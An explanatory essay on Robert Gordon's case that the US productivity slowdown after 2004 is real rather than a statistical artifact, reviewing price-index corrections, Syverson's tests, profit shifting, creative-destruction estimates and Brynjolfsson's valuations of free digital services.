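# Robert J. Gordon on whether slow productivity growth is a measurement error

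## The slowdown after 2004 and Gordon's case that it is real

Robert J. Gordon is an American macroeconomist at Northwestern University who studies long-run economic growth and the accuracy of price statistics. He is a leading figure in a dispute about US productivity, the amount the economy produces per hour of work. Productivity growth fell by more than half after 2004, while smartphones and social networks were spreading. Some economists concluded that official statistics left out the gains from digital products, but Gordon thinks the slowdown really happened.

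Gordon does not think the official statistics are accurate. In *Introduction and Summary of Findings*, the opening chapter of his book on durable goods, Gordon (1990) compared official price indexes with his own, which he built from 25,650 prices in mail-order catalogs, consumer magazines, transport records and similar sources. Between 1947 and 1983, the official index for business equipment rose 2.9 percentage points a year faster than his. Using his index nearly doubled the measured growth of real equipment investment, from 3.2 to 6.1 percent a year. In 1995 he joined the Boskin Commission, which the Senate Finance Committee set up to look for errors in the consumer price index (CPI). The commission concluded that the CPI overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Gordon's case for a real slowdown therefore rests on the errors having been about as large before 2004 as after.

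### What the statistics measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. That value rises with prices as well as with output, so statisticians divide spending on each kind of product by a price index, called the price deflator, to get a quantity. Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. Over long periods, it mainly reflects innovation, broadly defined.

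A hypothetical factory sells $100,000 worth of computers one year and $104,000 worth the next, with the same staff working the same hours. If the deflator for computers rises 3 percent, measured real output and labor productivity both grow about 1 percent. But if the second year's computers are better, and prices for computers of the same quality rose only 1 percent, then real output and labor productivity actually grew about 3 percent. The two-point error in the deflator lowers measured growth in both labor productivity and TFP by two points. If extra machinery in the factory explains half a point of growth, measured TFP growth is 0.5 percent, when the correct figure is 2.5 percent.

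### The record to 2015 and the missing output

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, splits the postwar record into four periods. The table sets his figures for labor productivity beside two series that Gordon uses. Gordon's TFP figures appear in his published comment on *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), economists at the Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund. His figures for labor productivity in the whole economy come from Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*

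| Growth, percent a year | Labor productivity, nonfarm business (Syverson) | TFP, business sector (Gordon's comment on Byrne and colleagues) | Labor productivity, whole economy (Gordon) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postwar boom | 2.73 (1947–73) | 2.10 (1947–73) | 2.61 (1950–70) |
| First slowdown | 1.55 (1974–94) | 0.52 (1973–95) | 1.50 (1970–96) |
| Revival | 2.84 (1995–2004) | 1.99 (1995–2004) | 2.38 (1996–2006) |
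| Second slowdown | 1.32 (2005–15) | 0.48 (2004–15) | 0.93 (2006–16) |

The series differ in coverage and in where they put the breaks, but they show the same pattern. The last drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Syverson's test puts the probability of a gap this large at about 1 in 90 if the underlying growth rate had stayed the same. Byrne and colleagues find that both labor productivity and TFP had already slowed sharply in 2004–07, so the recession of 2008–09 did not start the drop.

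To see how much is at stake, Syverson converts the slowdown into dollars. Labor productivity in nonfarm business grew 0.711 percent a quarter in 1995–2004 and 0.330 percent a quarter from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015, a loss of 0.381 points each quarter. The loss compounds over the 43 quarters after the end of 2004. Had the earlier pace continued, output in the final quarter would have been higher by a factor of

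1.00381^43 = 1.178,

which is 17.8 percent. GDP was then running at $18.06 trillion a year, so the missing output comes to $3.21 trillion, or $10,000 per person. The calculation leaves hours of work as they actually were. It does not pretend that the recession's job losses never happened.

Applying 17.8 percent to all of GDP is doubtful because the nonfarm business series leaves out farms, government and households, which make up about a quarter of the economy. If the slowdown affected only the sectors the series covers, the missing output falls to $2.4 trillion. A series that includes farming shows a larger slowdown, which gives $3.5 trillion when applied to all of GDP. Syverson settles on $2.7 trillion, using a productivity series for the whole economy built with unpublished data on hours that Gordon gave him. That is 15 percent of GDP, or $8,400 per person. Byrne and colleagues independently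 did a similar calculation and got $3 trillion for the business sector, in 2009 prices.

Against a total of this size, someone who discovers $50 billion of uncounted digital output has explained about 2 percent of the slowdown.

### Two ways to miss output

According to the mismeasurement explanation, much of the post-2004 slowdown is an illusion because statistics increasingly miss gains from digital goods. Syverson distinguishes two forms of this explanation.

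In one form, the value of new products no longer shows up in their prices. People spend hours a day on services that cost them little or nothing, and GDP counts products at what buyers pay. If prices capture a smaller share of what products are worth to users than they did before 2004, measured output growth will slow even if the benefits keep growing at the old rate. In the other form, buyers do pay for the products, but the deflators rise too fast or fall too slowly, by a wider margin than before. The computer factory above is an example.

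Syverson's list of proponents of the mismeasurement explanation includes Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, the economic historian Joel Mokyr, the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein, and Jan Hatzius and Kris Dawsey of Goldman Sachs. They did not all make the same claim, and some who suspected a growing error expected it to be small. *Are we overestimating inflation again*, a 2015 Money and Banking blog post, argues that there was good reason to think price measurement had got worse, but puts the possible extra error at perhaps a quarter of a point a year. That would account for a sixth of the fall in productivity growth, which was about one and a half points.

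Both forms require the error to have grown. Suppose that statisticians understated productivity growth by one percentage point a year throughout. Correcting Syverson's figures would raise growth in 1995–2004 from 2.84 to 3.84 percent, and growth after 2004 from 1.32 to 2.32 percent. Americans would be much richer than the statistics show, but the slowdown would still be 1.52 points. It would disappear only if the error after 2004 exceeded the earlier error by 1.52 points a year for a decade.

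A list of things that GDP misses today proves little, since a similar list existed in the 1990s. Byrne and colleagues recall that video recorders and cell phones entered the CPI a decade or so after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by about 80 percent. In the discussion of their paper, Feldstein stressed a long-term bias in the measurement of new products and, above all, of services, where about 80 percent of private-sector employees work. He may well be right, but a bias that has been there all along means that true growth was higher than measured growth in every period. It doesn't change the size of the drop between periods.

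### Gordon's argument from constant methods

In his comment on Byrne and colleagues, Gordon examines TFP growth since 1947. TFP grew 2.10 percent a year until 1973, 0.52 percent until 1995, 1.99 percent until 2004 and 0.48 percent from then to 2015. If measurement error explained these swings, an error of about 1.5 percentage points a year must have appeared after 1973, vanished in 1995 and returned in 2004. Yet government statisticians used much the same techniques throughout. Gordon calls this explanation implausible for each of the three changes.

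This argument works well against the view that slow productivity growth is generally a statistical artifact. It is less decisive against the narrower claim that the slowdown of the 1970s and the revival of the 1990s both happened but the latest drop is an illusion. Someone could defend that claim on the grounds that free digital services on this scale were new. Measurement error can also grow while the methods stay the same, if people shift their spending toward things those methods measure badly. In 1994, the economist Zvi Griliches raised this possibility about the first slowdown, pointing out that it had fallen mainly on poorly measured industries.

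The mismeasurement explanation is hard to reconcile with the productivity revival just before 2004. Household internet access rose from 5 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 2004, then more slowly to 75 percent in 2013. If the spread of hard-to-measure digital products depresses the productivity figures, they should have been weak in the decade of fastest adoption, but they were the best since the early 1970s. A defender of the mismeasurement explanation has to say why the statistics miss products that arrived after 2004 so much more completely than they missed e-mail, search engines and online shopping.

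Gordon restated the argument in 2018, using labor productivity for the whole economy and dating the break to 2006. For measurement error to explain the changes in growth, measurement would have had to get worse by 1.11 points a year after 1970, better by 0.88 points after 1996, and worse again by 1.45 points after 2006. In 2016 he had described the methods as roughly constant, but he now added that official price indexes had steadily improved since the Boskin Commission reported in 1996. The error would therefore have had to grow after 2006 even as the agencies' methods improved.

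Gordon (2006), in *The Boskin Commission Report*, breaks down the Boskin Commission's estimate of 1.1 points. The largest part, 0.6 points, came from new products and quality improvements, which the commission assessed separately for 27 categories of spending. Another 0.4 points came from substitution, because the CPI priced a fixed basket and did not account for shoppers buying more of what had become relatively cheap. The remaining 0.1 points came from the move to discount stores, which the index did not record as a fall in prices.

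Ten years later, Gordon thought the commission's estimate had been slightly too low, and that the right figure for 1995–96 was 1.2 to 1.3 points. He put the bias in 2006 at about 0.8 points, or at least 1.0 with a proper allowance for new products and longer lives. Brent Moulton, a former Bureau of Economic Analysis official, later estimated that the CPI still overstates inflation by about 0.85 points a year, according to Brookings' *Measuring inflation*.

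These estimates give Gordon limited support. The known change in CPI bias since the mid-1990s is between a quarter and half a point, far short of 1.45 points, and it is in the wrong direction to explain the slowdown. A shrinking overstatement of inflation makes recent growth look better relative to the 1990s, which would hide part of a slowdown. But the CPI covers only consumer prices, and business equipment, where Gordon had found the largest errors in 1990, has its own deflators. The commission also did not make its own estimates of what new products were worth to users beyond the price. Its findings therefore count against the claim that deflator errors explain the slowdown, but have little bearing on free services.

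Gordon's own research gives another reason for caution, because it shows that errors in measuring prices can change over time. He found that for much of the twentieth century the CPI understated increases in clothing prices and rents, by a margin that narrowed after 1985. Including this effect would lower the commission's figure for quality and new products from 0.6 points to 0.4, a small change compared with the swings in productivity. Showing that the errors stayed constant after 2004 requires checking the products themselves as well as the history. Byrne and colleagues did such a check and found no evidence that the errors had grown.

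### A one-time conversion

If the slowdown is real, the pattern of fast, slow, fast and slow growth needs another explanation. Gordon treats the decade after 1995 as the exception. In his 2016 comment he describes it as a "one-time-only conversion" in which computers and software replaced typewriters, calculating machines and file cabinets. Once firms had made the change, growth went back to normal. This account closely fits the figures for TFP, which grew 0.52 percent a year before the revival and 0.48 percent a year after it.

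Gordon (2014) describes the conversion in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*. In 1970, an office needed rooms of clerks at electric typewriters, who retyped a whole document when someone changed a paragraph. By 2000 every office had personal computers with an internet connection, and by 2005 it had flat screens too. "But then progress stopped," he writes. His own economics department had the same number of office staff in 2013 as in 2002, doing the same jobs. In the 2018 paper he adds the example of electronic catalogs, which replaced library card drawers and car dealers' thick parts books, and says that Google, Amazon and Wikipedia had reached their present form by 2006.

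Productivity growth did not exactly track investment in computers. Firms bought computers for decades before 1995 without any visible surge in productivity, and investment in information technology fell after 2000 while productivity kept growing fast until early 2004. Gordon attributes the fast growth after 2000 to the time it takes to put new equipment to good use. Airports, for example, installed check-in kiosks in 2001–04 with technology from the late 1990s. For the earlier period, he argues that the first computers did help and that the slowdown would have been worse without them. This is possible but hard to test. Europe is a bigger puzzle, because Western European firms also bought computers but labor productivity growth there did not revive. It fell from 2.73 percent a year in 1970–96 to 1.50 percent in 1996–2006 and 0.55 percent in the following decade. Gordon concedes that the reasons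 for the difference "are not well understood".

Gordon has a stronger explanation for why the American productivity revival was short. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water changed homes, factories, farms and transport, and rapid growth lasted from 1920 to 1970. The digital revolution transformed office work in every industry, but it did much less for construction, mining, transportation, education and health care.

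The slowdown could be real without being permanent. In 2014 Gordon forecast labor productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year for the next 25 to 40 years. Martin Baily, the other economist who commented on Byrne and colleagues in 2016, agreed that measurement error could not explain the slowdown, but he doubted that the gains from information technology were over. Syverson notes that the gains from electricity and the combustion engine came in several waves, so the surge of 1995–2004 need not have been the only one.

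## The evidence from business output, prices and incomes

IT equipment is the natural place to look for an error that grew after 2004. In the official figures, the prices businesses paid for IT equipment and software fell 6.1 percent a year in 1995–2004, but only 1.4 percent a year in the following decade. Progress in computing may have slowed, or statisticians may have begun to miss more of it. To find out which, Byrne and colleagues rebuilt the price indexes for the whole postwar period, using outside research that statisticians had not always included in the official figures.

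### Correcting the prices

Personal computers illustrate the problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses a hedonic index for them, meaning it estimates how much each feature adds to a computer's price and subtracts the value of added features from the price change. Yet from 2010 the official index for business PCs moved almost exactly in line with the average PC price. If the index were right, PCs of a given price would not have improved at all in about five years.

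Part of the problem was that the BLS adjusted mainly for technical features such as clock speed, while chip designers were raising performance in other ways. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had compared two hedonic indexes for microprocessors, one based on technical features and the other on benchmark scores, which measure how fast a chip completes standard tasks. The benchmark index fell over 20 percentage points a year faster in 2000–13. Since the processor makes up about 15 percent of a PC's value, Byrne and colleagues estimated that the BLS index for PCs was off by roughly 4 points a year. The official index for storage equipment fell 12 percent a year from 1993 to 2014, while the price of a gigabyte on a hard disk fell 35 percent a year.

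Byrne and colleagues had much less research to draw on for software and for specialized equipment such as medical scanners, so they made assumptions. Scanners contain much the same electronics as computers, but their official prices had barely fallen. The researchers closed about a third of the gap between the price trends for scanners and computers. They made a similar partial correction for software that firms commission or write themselves.

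The table shows how much faster their corrected prices fell than the official ones, and how businesses divided their IT spending.

| | Price error 1995–2004, points a year | Price error 2004–14, points a year | Share of IT investment 1995–2004, % | Share of IT investment 2004–14, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers and peripherals | 8.0 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 14.5 |
| Communications equipment | 5.8 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 17.0 |
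| Specialized equipment | 8.3 | 5.4 | 17.3 | 20.4 |
| Software | 1.4 | 0.9 | 39.3 | 48.2 |
| All IT investment | 5.1 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

Gordon relies on the bottom row. The error was about the same size in both periods, and the corrected index also fell much more slowly in the second, by 5.9 percent a year compared with 11.2 percent in the first. He concludes that technical progress in IT equipment really did slow. This conclusion doesn't depend on the assumptions about software and specialized equipment, because without them the errors are 3.1 and 3.0 points.

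But the error for computers grew by half, and the total stayed level only because businesses spent less of their IT budgets on computers and because the errors assumed for the other categories got smaller. By the second period, 68 percent of IT investment was in the two categories with the least price research. Byrne and colleagues write that their confidence in even the corrected indexes "has deteriorated markedly".

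### From price errors to productivity

A price error lowers measured output growth in proportion to the product's weight in domestic output. Computers and communications equipment made in the United States were 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s and 0.5 percent in 2014. A price error of 10 points a year would have lowered measured output growth by 0.29 points in the late 1990s, but by only 0.05 points in 2014. The error would have had to grow almost sixfold to lower growth by the same amount in 2014 as in the late 1990s.

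One reason for the decline is that businesses spent less on this equipment. In his comment on the paper, Gordon notes that investment in computers fell from 1.00 percent of GDP in 1999–2000 to 0.45 percent in 2014–15. The other reason is that production moved abroad. He puts the imported share of computer purchases at 17.8 percent in 2002 and 87.9 percent in 2011–13. Byrne and colleagues, citing the same research, say the share has risen from 50 to 90 percent since 1995. The two starting points are hard to reconcile, but both accounts end with imports at about 90 percent.

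Imports matter because GDP counts only what a country makes itself. Suppose a country bakes $1,000 worth of bread, eats $950 worth and exports the rest to pay for $50 worth of computers for its bakeries. GDP is consumption plus investment plus exports minus imports:

950 + 50 + 50 − 50 = 1,000.

The next year the bakeries again spend $50 on computers, but the price for a given quality has dropped 20 percent, so they get what would have cost $62.50 the year before. Statisticians record both investment and imports as $62.50 if they notice the drop, or as $50 if they miss it. GDP is $1,000 either way, because the country baked the same amount of bread. Missing a price drop on imported phones wouldn't change GDP either, because the phones are added to consumption and then subtracted as imports.

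TFP growth is still mismeasured, because the bakeries have more computing power than the statistics show. Suppose that in a later year bread output grows 2 percent with no change in hours, and that capital grows 3 percent while the official figure is 1 percent. If capital accounts for 30 percent of costs, measured TFP growth is 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 percent. The correct figure is 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1 percent, so 0.6 percentage points of growth that came from better machines are wrongly attributed to innovation.

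Even for equipment made domestically, price errors have little effect on TFP. Suppose statisticians miss *q* points of investment growth every year, investment is a share *s<sub>I</sub>* of output, and capital earns a share *s<sub>K</sub>* of income. True output then grows *s<sub>I</sub>q* points faster than measured. But in the long run the capital stock also grows *q* points faster than measured, which accounts for *s<sub>K</sub>q* points of output growth. The correction to TFP growth is therefore (*s<sub>I</sub>* − *s<sub>K</sub>*)*q*. Capital's share of income is larger than investment's share of output, so the correction lowers TFP growth.

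### What the 0.31 points cover

Gordon reports that errors lowered measured growth in labor productivity by 0.49 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 and by 0.18 points in 2004–14. Correcting them makes the post-2004 slowdown 0.31 points larger. Gordon's 2018 paper attributes this figure to correcting price indexes, but it also includes other corrections. The next table adds the corrections of Byrne and colleagues one at a time. The last row adds their rough estimates for four other sources of error.

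| Corrections included | Labor productivity growth 1995–2004, points | Labor productivity growth 2004–14, points | Slowdown in labor productivity | Slowdown in TFP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers and communications | +0.27 | +0.13 | 0.14 larger | 0.13 larger |
| Also software and specialized equipment | +0.38 | +0.19 | 0.19 larger | 0.16 larger |
| Also intangible investment | +0.49 | +0.18 | 0.31 larger | 0.04 larger |
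| Also globalization, fracking, e-commerce and internet access | about +0.4 | about +0.3 | about 0.1 larger | about 0.15 smaller |

Price errors account for 0.19 of the 0.31 points. The remaining 0.12 come from intangible investment, meaning spending on lasting assets without physical form. The national accounts already count software and research, and Byrne and colleagues also counted training, reorganization, branding and design. This spending added more to growth before 2004 than after.

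The corrections in the last row have the opposite effect and make the slowdown smaller. When American firms switched to cheaper foreign suppliers, the official indexes did not record the saving as a fall in price. Statisticians therefore understated imports and overstated GDP growth, by about 0.1 points a year in 1995–2004 and much less afterwards. Fracking, which opened up oil and gas deposits that had been too costly to use, adds about 0.05 points after 2004. Faster internet connections and the wider choice in online shops add a few hundredths of a point. Together these corrections offset about 0.2 of Gordon's 0.31 points.

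With all the corrections included, the slowdown in labor productivity is about 0.1 points larger than the published 1.8, and the slowdown in TFP is slightly smaller than the published 1.3. Gordon's claim that better measurement makes the slowdown clearly worse therefore depends on leaving out the last row. His main point holds with or without that row, because no version of the corrections removes more than a small part of the slowdown.

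Gordon also argues that the 1990s correction may be too small. William Nordhaus estimated that the price of computing power fell 57.5 percent a year in 1990–2002, about twice as fast as Byrne and colleagues' corrected computer price index fell in 1995–2004. Nordhaus measured raw performance and included the move from mainframes to PCs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. If the error was larger in the years when the United States still made many of its own computers, the true slowdown would also be larger.

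These results also bear on Gordon's argument from constant methods, because constant methods did not produce a constant error. For microprocessors, the error grew while the method stayed the same. The official index followed the price of each chip model over time, which worked while manufacturers cut the prices of old chips as new ones came out. Once the posted prices of existing chips stopped moving much, the index understated the decline in chip prices, according to a 2018 study that *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper on price indexes for AI services, summarizes.

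The effect on productivity still shrank, because IT equipment made up a smaller share of what the country produced. This is worse for the mismeasurement explanation than a constant error, because correcting for it makes the slowdown larger. The changes in the error were also small. Correcting for IT prices and intangibles adds 0.30 percentage points to annual growth in labor productivity in 1978–95, 0.49 in 1995–2004 and 0.18 in 2004–14, while measured growth rose by 1.8 points and then fell by as much.

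### Industries that are easier to measure

Productivity growth slowed even in industries whose output is easy to measure, which would not be expected if measurement error caused the slowdown. Byrne and colleagues sorted industries into four groups: IT producers; wholesale and retail trade; other well-measured industries, such as farming, utilities and most manufacturing; and poorly measured industries. TFP growth slowed after 2004 in all four, especially in trade and the other well-measured industries. In 2007–13 the poorly measured group made a substantial positive contribution to total TFP growth, as finance improved and construction stopped dragging the total down.

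They also tested whether the economy had shifted toward industries that are hard to measure. The share of those industries in output rose by about 10 percentage points between 1987 and 2013, but holding every industry at its 1987 share barely changes the slowdown. The shift is also too small to have hidden much growth. Only about half of it, or 5 percent of the economy, came after 1998. If statisticians understated growth in the poorly measured industries by 2 percentage points a year throughout, that later shift would add 0.1 points to the total error.

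The recorded slowdown is doubtful in retail trade. In the discussion of the paper, John Haltiwanger pointed out that data on individual firms showed no sign of the collapse in retail productivity that appears in the industry figures after 2004. Large chains were still displacing single shops, and their productivity advantage was as wide as before, which should have kept retail productivity growing. Byrne and colleagues also acknowledge that even well-measured industries may have unrecorded gains in quality. But productivity growth slowed in about two-thirds of all industries, so an error in retail could account for only part of the pattern.

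### Syverson's tests

Syverson asked what else would have to be true if digital products had caused a large measurement error, then checked whether those things were true. He did not try to correct any prices.

Syverson's first test compares countries. If statistics miss the gains from digital technology, measured productivity growth should have slowed most where people use or produce the most of it. Labor productivity grew more slowly in 2005–14 than in 1995–2004 in 29 of 30 developed countries, all except Spain, and average growth fell from 2.58 to 1.38 percent a year. Leaving out the crisis years 2008 and 2009, growth still slowed in 25 countries. He then compared the size of the slowdown with the share of households that had broadband in 2007, for 25 countries, and with IT industries' share of the economy, for 24.

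Neither comparison showed a statistically significant relationship. The estimated effect of broadband was almost zero, at −0.001 points of growth for each extra percentage point of households connected. But the standard error was 0.008, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The data can't rule out an extra half point of slowdown in a country with 30 points more broadband coverage. IT production showed a weak relationship in the expected direction, but it came mostly from Ireland and nearly vanished when he dropped that country. A separate study by Roberto Cardarelli and Lusine Lusinyan found no relationship across US states either.

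The second test asks how fast the digital industries would have had to grow. Syverson grouped computer and electronics manufacturing, computer services and the whole information sector, which includes software, telecommunications, film and broadcasting. He chose a wide definition on purpose, to give the mismeasurement explanation as much room as possible. Adjusted for inflation, the output of these industries rose from $854.5 billion in 2004 to about $1.4 trillion in 2015. Adding his estimate of the missing output, $2.7 trillion, would bring the 2015 figure to $4.1 trillion, nearly five times the 2004 level. Employment in the group rose only 3.6 percent, so output per worker would have had to rise by

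(4.1 / 0.8545) / 1.036 − 1 = 363 percent

in 11 years. In durable goods manufacturing, the fastest-growing major sector of the 1995–2004 boom, productivity rose 83 percent over that whole period. With updated data a few months later, Syverson put the required rise for the digital industries at 415 percent, against a measured 80 percent.

It is hard to believe that statisticians missed growth on that scale in industries that made up 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004. But the result depends on assigning all the missing output to these industries, and some of the gains might have appeared in businesses that use digital products as inputs. Syverson therefore repeated the calculation with total sales, which would have had to triple, whereas measured sales rose 40 percent. The test does not cover errors in services such as health care that have little to do with digital products.

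Syverson's third test relies on the fact that a country's total income must equal the value of its output. Statisticians measure the two from different sources, and the results never quite match. If companies pay engineers to build products and then give them away, the wages appear in income but no matching sales appear in output. Measured income exceeded measured output by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year after 2004, which at first looks like support for the mismeasurement explanation.

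But income was already higher than output in every year from 1998 to 2004, when productivity was growing fast, and by a wider average margin of 0.6 percent. The extra income also did not go to workers. Between 2004 and 2014, employee compensation fell by 2.2 percentage points and profits and other operating surplus rose by 1.6 points as shares of gross domestic income, the measure of total income that Syverson compared with GDP. This is strong evidence against the idea that workers were paid to make products that consumers got for free. It is weaker evidence about services funded by advertising, because the companies that make them do sell something, the advertisements.

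Syverson does not think any single test is decisive, and he allows that measurement may have got worse for particular products. He argues that several unrelated kinds of evidence all count against a large error. The country and income tests alone would be weak support for Gordon. The calculation for the digital industries is stronger evidence, because their real output would have to have grown 170 percent, rather than the measured 64 percent, for measurement error to explain even a third of the missing output.

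### Profits booked abroad

None of these tests deals directly with output that American companies record in other countries. Martin Baily raised the issue in his comment on the 2016 paper. Companies still do much of their chip and phone design in the United States, but they have tax reasons to report the resulting profits elsewhere. If a company designs a phone in California and assigns the patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, part of the design's value counts as that country's output.

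Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues (2022), in *Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement*, estimate that 38 percent of the income attributed to US direct investment abroad in 1982–2016 really belonged to the United States. Shifted profits grew quickly from the mid-1990s to 2010 and then declined. In an earlier summary for VoxEU, *Offshore profits and domestic productivity*, they wrote that profit shifting made the productivity slowdown look larger than it was.

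Whether profit shifting explains any of the slowdown depends on the years compared. Gordon gives their 2017 estimates of how much US productivity growth the statistics missed: 0.1 points a year in 1994–2004, 0.25 points in 2004–08 and nothing in 2008–14. Profit shifting therefore explains about 0.15 points of the initial drop. Over the full decade after 2004, however, the average is 0.1 points, the same as in the decade before, so profit shifting explains none of the slowdown. Gordon points out that the correction makes the slowdown larger for the years after 2008.

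### New products and services

Later research found a large error that earlier work had mostly overlooked. When a product disappears from the shops, statisticians often have to guess how its price would have changed, and they usually assume it would have moved like the prices of products still on sale. In *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018) argue that this assumption misses growth whenever the product disappeared because a competitor brought out something better.

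They give an example in which 80 percent of products don't change and rise 4 percent in price. Another 10 percent are improved by their own makers, and their quality-adjusted prices fall 6 percent. The last 10 percent are replaced by better products from competitors, and quality-adjusted prices there also fall 6 percent. True inflation is therefore 2 percent. Statisticians who ignore the last group and average the others get 2.9 percent, so they understate growth by 0.9 percentage points.

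To estimate the size of this error in the real economy, Aghion and colleagues looked at how quickly established workplaces lose ground to new ones. If customers are moving to new shops, restaurants and factories, these must be offering something better or cheaper. Their formula is

missing growth = ln(*S*<sub>before</sub> / *S*<sub>after</sub>) / (σ − 1),

where *S* is the share of employment at workplaces that operate in both years, and σ measures how readily customers switch between producers. With σ = 3, a 2 percent fall in the share of established workplaces implies about one point of missing growth. If customers switch more readily, the same fall implies less, because a small advantage is then enough to win them over.

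Estimates from Census data put the growth missed by official statistics at 0.52 percentage points a year in 1983–95, 0.48 in 1996–2005 and 0.65 in 2006–13. The error grew by 0.17 points after 2005, while measured productivity growth fell by 1.70 points, so the increase explains a tenth of the slowdown. The size of the error supports the view that official statistics understate progress, but its small increase supports Gordon's view that mismeasurement does not explain most of the slowdown.

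The estimate of that change is less secure than it appears from the headline figures. When Aghion and colleagues used payrolls instead of employee numbers, missing growth rose from 0.31 to 0.73 points, enough to explain a quarter of the slowdown. When they counted new workplaces immediately, instead of after five years, missing growth fell from 0.27 to 0.14. The method also assumes that new products come from new workplaces. That is reasonable for restaurants and shops, which account for most of the missing growth, but less so for a software company launching a new service from its existing offices.

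The method cannot detect an error in health care, education or construction. The data on markups implied that customers in these industries treat all producers as interchangeable, which makes σ infinite and missing growth zero by assumption. These are among the industries where economists worry most about measurement. Baily had expected measurement error to explain a good part of the slowdown until he read the work of Byrne and colleagues, but he still objected that nobody was making a serious effort to record improvements in hospital care. He also found it suspicious that the contribution of services and construction to TFP growth between 1987 and 2013 was zero or negative. Sichel warned against concluding that measurement problems no longer mattered, and said they were largest in technology, education and health care. Feldstein thought that measuring improvements in the output of many services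 would prove hopelessly difficult.

Gordon's case is compatible with all of this, as long as the errors in measuring services output did not grow much. No one has shown that they stayed the same, but they would have had to grow a lot to explain the slowdown. If services make up about 80 percent of business output, as they do of private employment, statisticians would have to be understating the growth of services output by over 2 percentage points a year more than before 2004 to account for a slowdown of 1.8 points. An error in measuring hospitals or schools would not explain why productivity growth also fell in manufacturing.

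## Free digital services and the value that GDP leaves out

Better price indexes do not help with services that have no price. A Google search adds nothing to household consumption in GDP, however useful it is. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) note that the average American spent 22.5 hours a week online in 2018. Yet the information sector made up 4 to 5 percent of GDP in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier. Living standards may therefore have risen faster after 2004 than GDP shows.

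GDP leaves out consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Someone who would have paid up to $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70 has a surplus of $30. When a service is free, its entire value to users is surplus.

GDP can even fall when consumers gain. Suppose someone buys a phone for $200 and a camera for $150, and later replaces both with a $200 phone that has an equally good camera. The buyer saves $150, but measured output falls by $150 unless statisticians treat the camera as an improvement in the phone. Photography changed in much this way. Brynjolfsson (2025) reports in *GDP-B*, a talk on his proposed extension of GDP, that people took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the cost of a photo fell from 50 cents to nothing.

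### Asking people what they would accept

Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from how much people buy as the price changes, which doesn't work when the price is always zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead ran experiments in 2016 and 2017, asking a representative sample of US Facebook users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a payment. The offers ranged from $1 to $1,000, and each person saw only one. To give everyone a reason to answer honestly, the researchers carried out the choice of one participant in 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook.

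The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the margins of error were too wide to show whether the value had fallen. In larger surveys without real payments, the researchers asked how much money people would accept to lose a whole category of services for a year. The median answer in 2017 was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for online maps, but only $322 for social media. Taken literally, the figure for search engines alone is about twice the missing output, which Syverson estimates at $8,400 per person.

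These survey figures are too high to take literally. The medians for the eight categories add up to about $32,000 a year, compared with disposable income of about $42,000 per person in 2015. Many people need search and email for their jobs, as the researchers acknowledge, and GDP already includes what workers produce with these tools.

The surveys also asked about losing a service completely, whereas GDP values every unit of a product at its market price. Justin Wolfers explained the difference in the discussion of the 2016 paper by Byrne and colleagues. Someone might pay $200,000 for the six glasses of water needed to stay alive, but very little for the seventh and eighth. If national accounts included this value above the market price, they would consist largely of things like water, and Facebook would hardly matter.

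Offering people real money to give up a service does not solve every problem in measuring its value. In a Dutch laboratory, the median student wanted €536 to go without WhatsApp for a month, and nothing to give up Twitter. The students said they used WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and colleagues. A student who leaves alone loses that contact, but if everyone lost WhatsApp at once, they could move to another service together. The €536 therefore probably overstates what WhatsApp is worth to the group. Some users would also like to use these services less. Brynjolfsson cites a study by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that attributes 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control.

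### Adding the value to GDP

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, propose a measure that adds these benefits to GDP. They combined the two Facebook samples, which gave a median value of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. With 202 million American users in 2017, the total is

$506 × 202 million = $102 billion.

They add this value to GDP for 2017 and nothing for 2003, before Facebook existed. After inflation, GDP grew 28.82 percent over those 14 years, and GDP-B, which includes the added value, grew 29.50 percent. Including Facebook therefore adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

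A second method treats a new product as one that used to be too expensive for anyone to buy. The benefit from its arrival depends on how far the price fell, so the researchers need the price at which nobody would have used Facebook. They fitted a line to the experimental data and got $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, which raises Facebook's contribution to 0.11 points a year. That price is very uncertain. The researchers left out the $1 and $1,000 offers, and including them raises the price to $8,126 and the estimated welfare gain from $231 billion to $1,013 billion.

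The latest version, *GDP-B* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2025. It keeps the estimate of 0.05 to 0.11 points, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*. That is at most about 6 percent of a 1.8-point slowdown, but the estimate covers only Facebook.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked 213 Dutch students how much money they would accept to have their phone cameras sealed for a month. The median was about €68. Applied to the whole country, this amount would add 0.21 percentage points a year to Dutch growth. The manuscript's abstract gives 0.63 points for smartphones, but the calculation in the text supports only the lower figure.

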